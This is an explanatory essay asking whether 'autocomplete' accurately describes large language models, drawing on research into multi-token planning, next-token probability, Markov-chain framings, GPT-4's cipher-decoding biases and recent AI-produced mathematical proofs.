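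Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used the extra outputs only in training, so their models still wrote one token at a time. On puzzles with two paths of five nodes, ordinary training stayed at 50%, while predicting just one additional token raised accuracy to 100%. They also tried two tasks in which the model has to find most of the solution before it can safely write the first token:

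| Task | Next token only | Two tokens | Seven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a number by arithmetic) | 60.3% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT (satisfy a list of conditions) | 10.4% | 28.2% | 87.5% |

Blocking the shortcut only partly explains why multi-token training helps. Huang and colleagues built a branching version of the path puzzle in which the previous node never determines the next one. Ordinary training made progress on this version, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. For a simplified two-layer transformer and paths of three nodes, they proved that the additional target directly trains the first layer to find the goal. The second layer can then find the node that leads to the goal, so the model works backwards from the goal to work out a path that it writes forwards.

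The benefits vary with the task and the method. On the puzzle game Blocksworld, *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that one version of two-token prediction raised accuracy from 45.6% to 51.3% with the least training data, but only from 77.9% to 79.3% with the most. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens failed on a larger path puzzle, while one that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that training on several future tokens can make a model worse at predicting the next token. Models trained instead to predict their own next internal vector solved nearly all the path puzzles.

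Multi-token methods may also help with open-ended tasks. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed simple tasks that require a model to settle on a hidden pattern or connection before writing. Multi-token methods, including diffusion models, gave more varied and original results than next-token training, which led to more memorisation.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may also encourage planning. In pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" from the text before it has to predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning, a model that writes "a" instead has to continue from it. On the path puzzle, a reward for reaching the goal would not obviously help a model that must answer at once, because it gives no more information about the first node than the correct answer did. The puzzle is easier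 for a model that can write a draft, because it can trace the path backwards from the goal, one link per step, and then copy it out in the right order.

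## Is "autocomplete" an accurate description?

Someone who calls a language model "autocomplete" may be making any of three claims. The first is that it outputs probabilities for the next token. The second is that its developers trained it only to continue existing text. The third is that it picks words by matching the recent text against familiar word sequences, without working anything out. All three describe the word suggester on an older phone fairly well. A large model could fit one and not the others, so each claim needs its own evidence.

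### Critics and defenders

Nobody disputes the claim about output. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) cite paper titles that call language models multitask learners or general-purpose interfaces, and respond that these models are also simply "statistical next-word prediction systems". They also defend a moderate claim about training. Because training is mostly next-word prediction, they expect that task to influence everything a model does, much as our backs ache partly because our ancestors walked on four legs.

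*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known claim about mechanism. It argues that language pairs forms with meanings, but a model's training data contains only forms. It concludes that the generated text has no communicative intent or model of the world behind it, and seems coherent because readers automatically imagine an author. The paper calls such a system a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Bender has kept to this view. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she compared a model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, and said that correct output "is just by chance". *In defense of stochastic parrots* argues that the metaphor fits because parrots mimic speech without understanding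 words as people do.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the World Science Festival that these models "build an approximation of how people use words". He had expected more data to improve them but not to be enough for artificial general intelligence. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that later versions of GPT had fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed. Marcus agreed that correct answers had become more likely but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

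*Against LLM Reductionism* grants that the comparison with autocomplete has some truth. It objects to what people infer from the word "just", such as that models only memorise or cannot generalise beyond their training data. It points to evidence that models can learn general algorithms.

### Any writer has next-token probabilities

Suppose a weather service publishes one of four reports: "rain fell" on 30% of days, "rain stopped" on 20%, "snow fell" on 40% and "snow stopped" on 10%. We can describe the same service one word at a time. The first word is "rain" with probability 0.5, and after "rain" the next word is "fell" with probability 0.6. Multiplying these gives 0.3, the original probability of "rain fell".

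This works for any set of probabilities, because each factor after the first has a denominator that cancels the numerator before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=P(x_1)\cdot\frac{P(x_1,x_2)}{P(x_1)}\cdot\frac{P(x_1,x_2,x_3)}{P(x_1,x_2)}\cdots\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_T)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})}.$$

Each fraction is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. This is the chain rule, and it holds whatever produced the text. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats a chess game as a sentence with one token per move, so even a grandmaster has next-token probabilities. (A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so a model can only approximate a writer who never uses certain words.)

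Getting those probabilities right can take any amount of computation. To give "rain" a probability of 0.5, we had to add up the probabilities of all the complete reports that begin with it. For a longer text, that means adding up the probabilities of every possible ending. Or suppose the text describes a position in the board game Hex, followed by "The player who can force a win is". The correct next token is a single word, but finding it requires solving the position.

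The output format doesn't determine how deep the mechanism is. A network can ignore the Hex position, always output "White", and be right about half the time. Theorems about chain of thought show that how much work a model can do before it answers depends on its layers and on the steps it writes down.

### Predicting people or being right

Suppose 70% of people who answer a trick question in the training text get it wrong. A model that has only learned to continue text gets the lowest average penalty by giving the wrong answer a 70% probability, which means copying people's mistakes.

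Reinforcement learning has a different target. For a prompt $x$, it tries to maximise the average reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

where the model with weights $\theta$ writes the whole answer $y$ and $R$ scores it. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward on the trick question is just the probability of the correct answer, and the best value is 100%. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* contrasts maximising reward with minimising prediction error, and suggests that the change helps explain the abilities of OpenAI's o1. *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025) dates that model's release to September 2024.

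Developers therefore taught models with this kind of training to do more than continue text, as they had with many earlier chatbots. McCoy and colleagues mention instruction tuning, which adjusts a model to human preferences, but left it out of their analysis because it was much shorter than pretraining.

Pretraining can still influence the result, though. Many versions of reinforcement learning add a penalty for moving far from the original model. If $P_0$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the best possible new model is

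$$P^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;P_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, a reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by about 7.4. On the trick question, this raises the correct answer's probability from 30% to 76%. But a correct answer that started at one in a million would still be under one in 100,000. The formula keeps the original probability as a factor, so answers that were unlikely as text can stay unlikely after training. A weaker penalty reduces this effect, as does rewarding written steps that make the right answer more probable.

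### What if it is only a Markov chain?

In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one. The simplest version for language uses the latest word as the state, with a table that lists how often each word follows it. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) prove that every autoregressive model with a finite context window is also a Markov chain, whatever its architecture. The state is everything in the window. Each step adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest.

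Two possible tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three give 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. The chain can move from 011 only to 110 or 111. Zekri and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model on a string of 40 such digits, then gave it every possible context and wrote down the complete 14-row table, which can replace a model of this size.

With 131,072 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of full windows is

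$$\left(2^{17}\right)^{1000}=2^{17{,}000}\approx 10^{5117}.$$

Nobody could store a table with that many rows, because the observable universe has only about $10^{80}$ atoms. There also isn't enough data to fill it in. Zekri and colleagues calculate that GPT-3 was trained on $5\times10^{11}$ tokens but has about $10^{9632}$ possible transitions. Most possible windows of text are gibberish, but excluding them would still leave too many. If every position had only two sensible options, a window of 1,000 tokens would have about $10^{301}$ sensible versions.

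So a real model can't be a table of contexts it has seen. GPT-3 uses its 175 billion weights to compute the row of next-token probabilities for a given context. The Markov description is correct, but it covers only which inputs the next token depends on. The argument over autocomplete is about how the model computes the probabilities from those inputs.

The same description fits any finite digital computer. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about $2^{137{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible states, not counting its disk. If it receives no input, its current state determines the next one, so it is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities are all 0 or 1. Chess engines and the software that checks mathematical proofs are Markov chains too.

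Part of the argument's appeal is that simple Markov chains soon forget where they started. Zekri and colleagues prove that a language model must eventually forget its prompt as well, provided it keeps generating for long enough. After $n$ tokens with a window of $K$, the remaining influence of the start is at most

$$(1-2\varepsilon)^{\lfloor n/K\rfloor-1},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in $K$ steps. Their toy model settled down after about 300 steps at the usual temperature. In the larger example, $\varepsilon$ can't exceed one in $2^{17{,}000}$, because the probabilities of all the windows have to add up to one. The bound therefore guarantees nothing until the model has written more than $2^{17{,}000}$ tokens. A real model may lose track of its prompt far sooner, but that would be a fact about the particular model, not a consequence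 of the theorem.

(The proof assumes that each prediction depends only on the tokens still in the window. If a program drops old tokens but keeps the stored keys and values of later ones, traces of the dropped text survive in them. The system is still a Markov chain, but its state then includes the cache.)

### Ciphers and likely sentences

One way to test whether models work by shallow matching is to make a task more or less familiar without changing the method it requires. McCoy and colleagues did this with 11 tasks and five models, including GPT-4. This is a better test than listing failures, which can't settle the question because critics can keep finding new failures while defenders wait for the next model.

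One task was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is popular on the internet for hiding spoilers. The researchers encoded ordinary sentences such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" and scrambled ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" The decoding is equally mechanical in both cases, but GPT-4 got 51% of the likely sentences right and 13% of the unlikely ones. Other tasks showed the same pattern:

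| GPT-4's task | Likely answer or common version | Unlikely answer or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

The first three rows vary how probable the answer is as text, and the last varies how common the task is. The size of the shift mattered even more. GPT-4 scored at least 50% on shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common ones online, and under 3% on all the others. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) notes that generalising from one shift to another should be easy.

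GPT-4 had evidently learned the lookup tables for some letter shifts well but had not learned a reliable general method. Too few layers can't explain why it did worse with a shift of 12 than with a shift of 13, because both take the same amount of computation, one lookup per letter in a table of 26.

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely sentences with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output}).$$

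The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the cipher, and the second measures how probable it is as ordinary text. With perfect decoding, only the correct answer fits, so the second factor matters only when the decoding is uncertain. In one example, GPT-4 wrote that names "were changed for security reasons" when the correct word was "chanted". The two words differ by one letter in the cipher, where "chanted" is *punagrq* and "changed" is *punatrq*.

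Suppose the model is 90% sure that the differing letter is "t", and "changed" is 20 times as probable as "chanted" in that sentence. The weights are 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.1 × 20 = 2 for "changed", so the model favors the wrong word. If it were 99% sure of the letter, the weights would be 0.99 and 0.2, and it would favor the right word. Identifying the letter more accurately therefore reduces the effect even if the model's preference for familiar text stays the same.

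"Autocomplete" is a poor description of GPT-4's answer with "changed" in it. That word shares six of its seven letters with the right answer, so GPT-4 must have done some real decoding. Bender's comparison with a Magic 8 Ball doesn't fit either, because guessing would almost never get a whole sentence right, and GPT-4 did so for 13% of sentences that nobody would ever write. However, "autocomplete" is a good description of one answer on a shift of 10, where the decoding failed and GPT-4 replaced a sentence about a professor with the familiar text "To be or not to be".

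McCoy and colleagues say that unlikely cases are harder for these models but not impossible, and that any system that models text would probably show a similar effect. People show it too, to some extent, though probably less. Letting GPT-4 reason step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers, but unlikely cases remained harder.

A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), found that o1 did much better on many tests but showed the same sensitivity to probability. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) then showed that generating a general strategy for a task and adding it to the prompt can help. The gains were larger on uncommon alphabet shifts, possibly because the strategies spell out what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. The strategies also helped weaker reasoning models, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. So part of the difficulty may be choosing the right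 procedure rather than carrying it out.

All the models in these tests are far less capable than the best models of late 2026. The results are good evidence that training on text prediction has lasting effects on a model's behavior, and that early reasoning training did not remove them. They don't show how strong those effects are in today's models.

### New proofs

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's models. The hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the primes are spread about as evenly as a random process would spread them. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. He meant the title to mock the "stochastic parrots" metaphor,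 but so many readers thought he was insulting the models that he had to add a note.

It followed several other results. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, lists the May refutation of an 80-year-old conjecture by Erdős and a September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. In October, according to Computational Complexity, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems.

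These results are hard to reconcile with matching familiar word sequences, because no model could have copied a proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved. The proof checker doesn't fully explain them either, since it rejects invalid steps but accepts valid ones that lead nowhere. If a proof took 100 steps, and only one of ten valid moves at each step led to it, there would be $10^{100}$ routes to try, so something in the system has to make good moves much more likely than they would be by chance.

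A narrower version of the matching claim could still be right. A system might recombine known techniques rather than known phrases, as human mathematicians often do. In August 2026, Gowers looked for a pattern in the problems that models had solved and found no satisfying one (*What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*). Models could prove difficult statements, but nearly all their most famous results were counterexamples, such as the one to the Jacobian conjecture, and finding a counterexample might seem closer to trial and error. The Riemann hypothesis weakens that explanation, because proving it means ruling out every exception.

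Bender and colleagues' argument about form and meaning is separate from the question of whether models only string likely words together. The proof checker Lean works purely on the form of a proof, and it is neither random nor shallow. So even if models have access only to form, it doesn't follow that they only string likely words together. We also can't conclude from a correct proof that a model understands anything.

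De Toffoli and Duede object instead that a proof should give people understanding and this one does not. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the ordinary-language version is 60,000 pages long and that Alpöge chose not to release it. This affects the proof's value to mathematicians, and it also matters for the question of mechanism, because nobody can yet read the proof to see which ideas the model used. The proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, is easier to study. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that experts have already understood it and written an exposition.

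Even a readable proof would not show how the system found it. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the architecture or training behind its October results, or about whether the model wrote each proof in one attempt or revised it repeatedly. He wrote that the system might be a step towards general intelligence, or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data that works only where a computer can check the answer. In the quantum result that Aaronson describes, the startup Physical Superintelligence ran one of Anthropic's internal models inside its own research software, and he doesn't know how much the model and the software each contributed.

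These unreleased systems probably write one token at a time, as most language models do, but the laboratories have not described them in enough detail for outsiders to confirm even that.

The proofs also don't show that the bias towards likely text has gone. Because a checker allows retries, a system could keep writing familiar but wrong lines, much as it might write "changed" for "chanted", and still end up with a correct proof.
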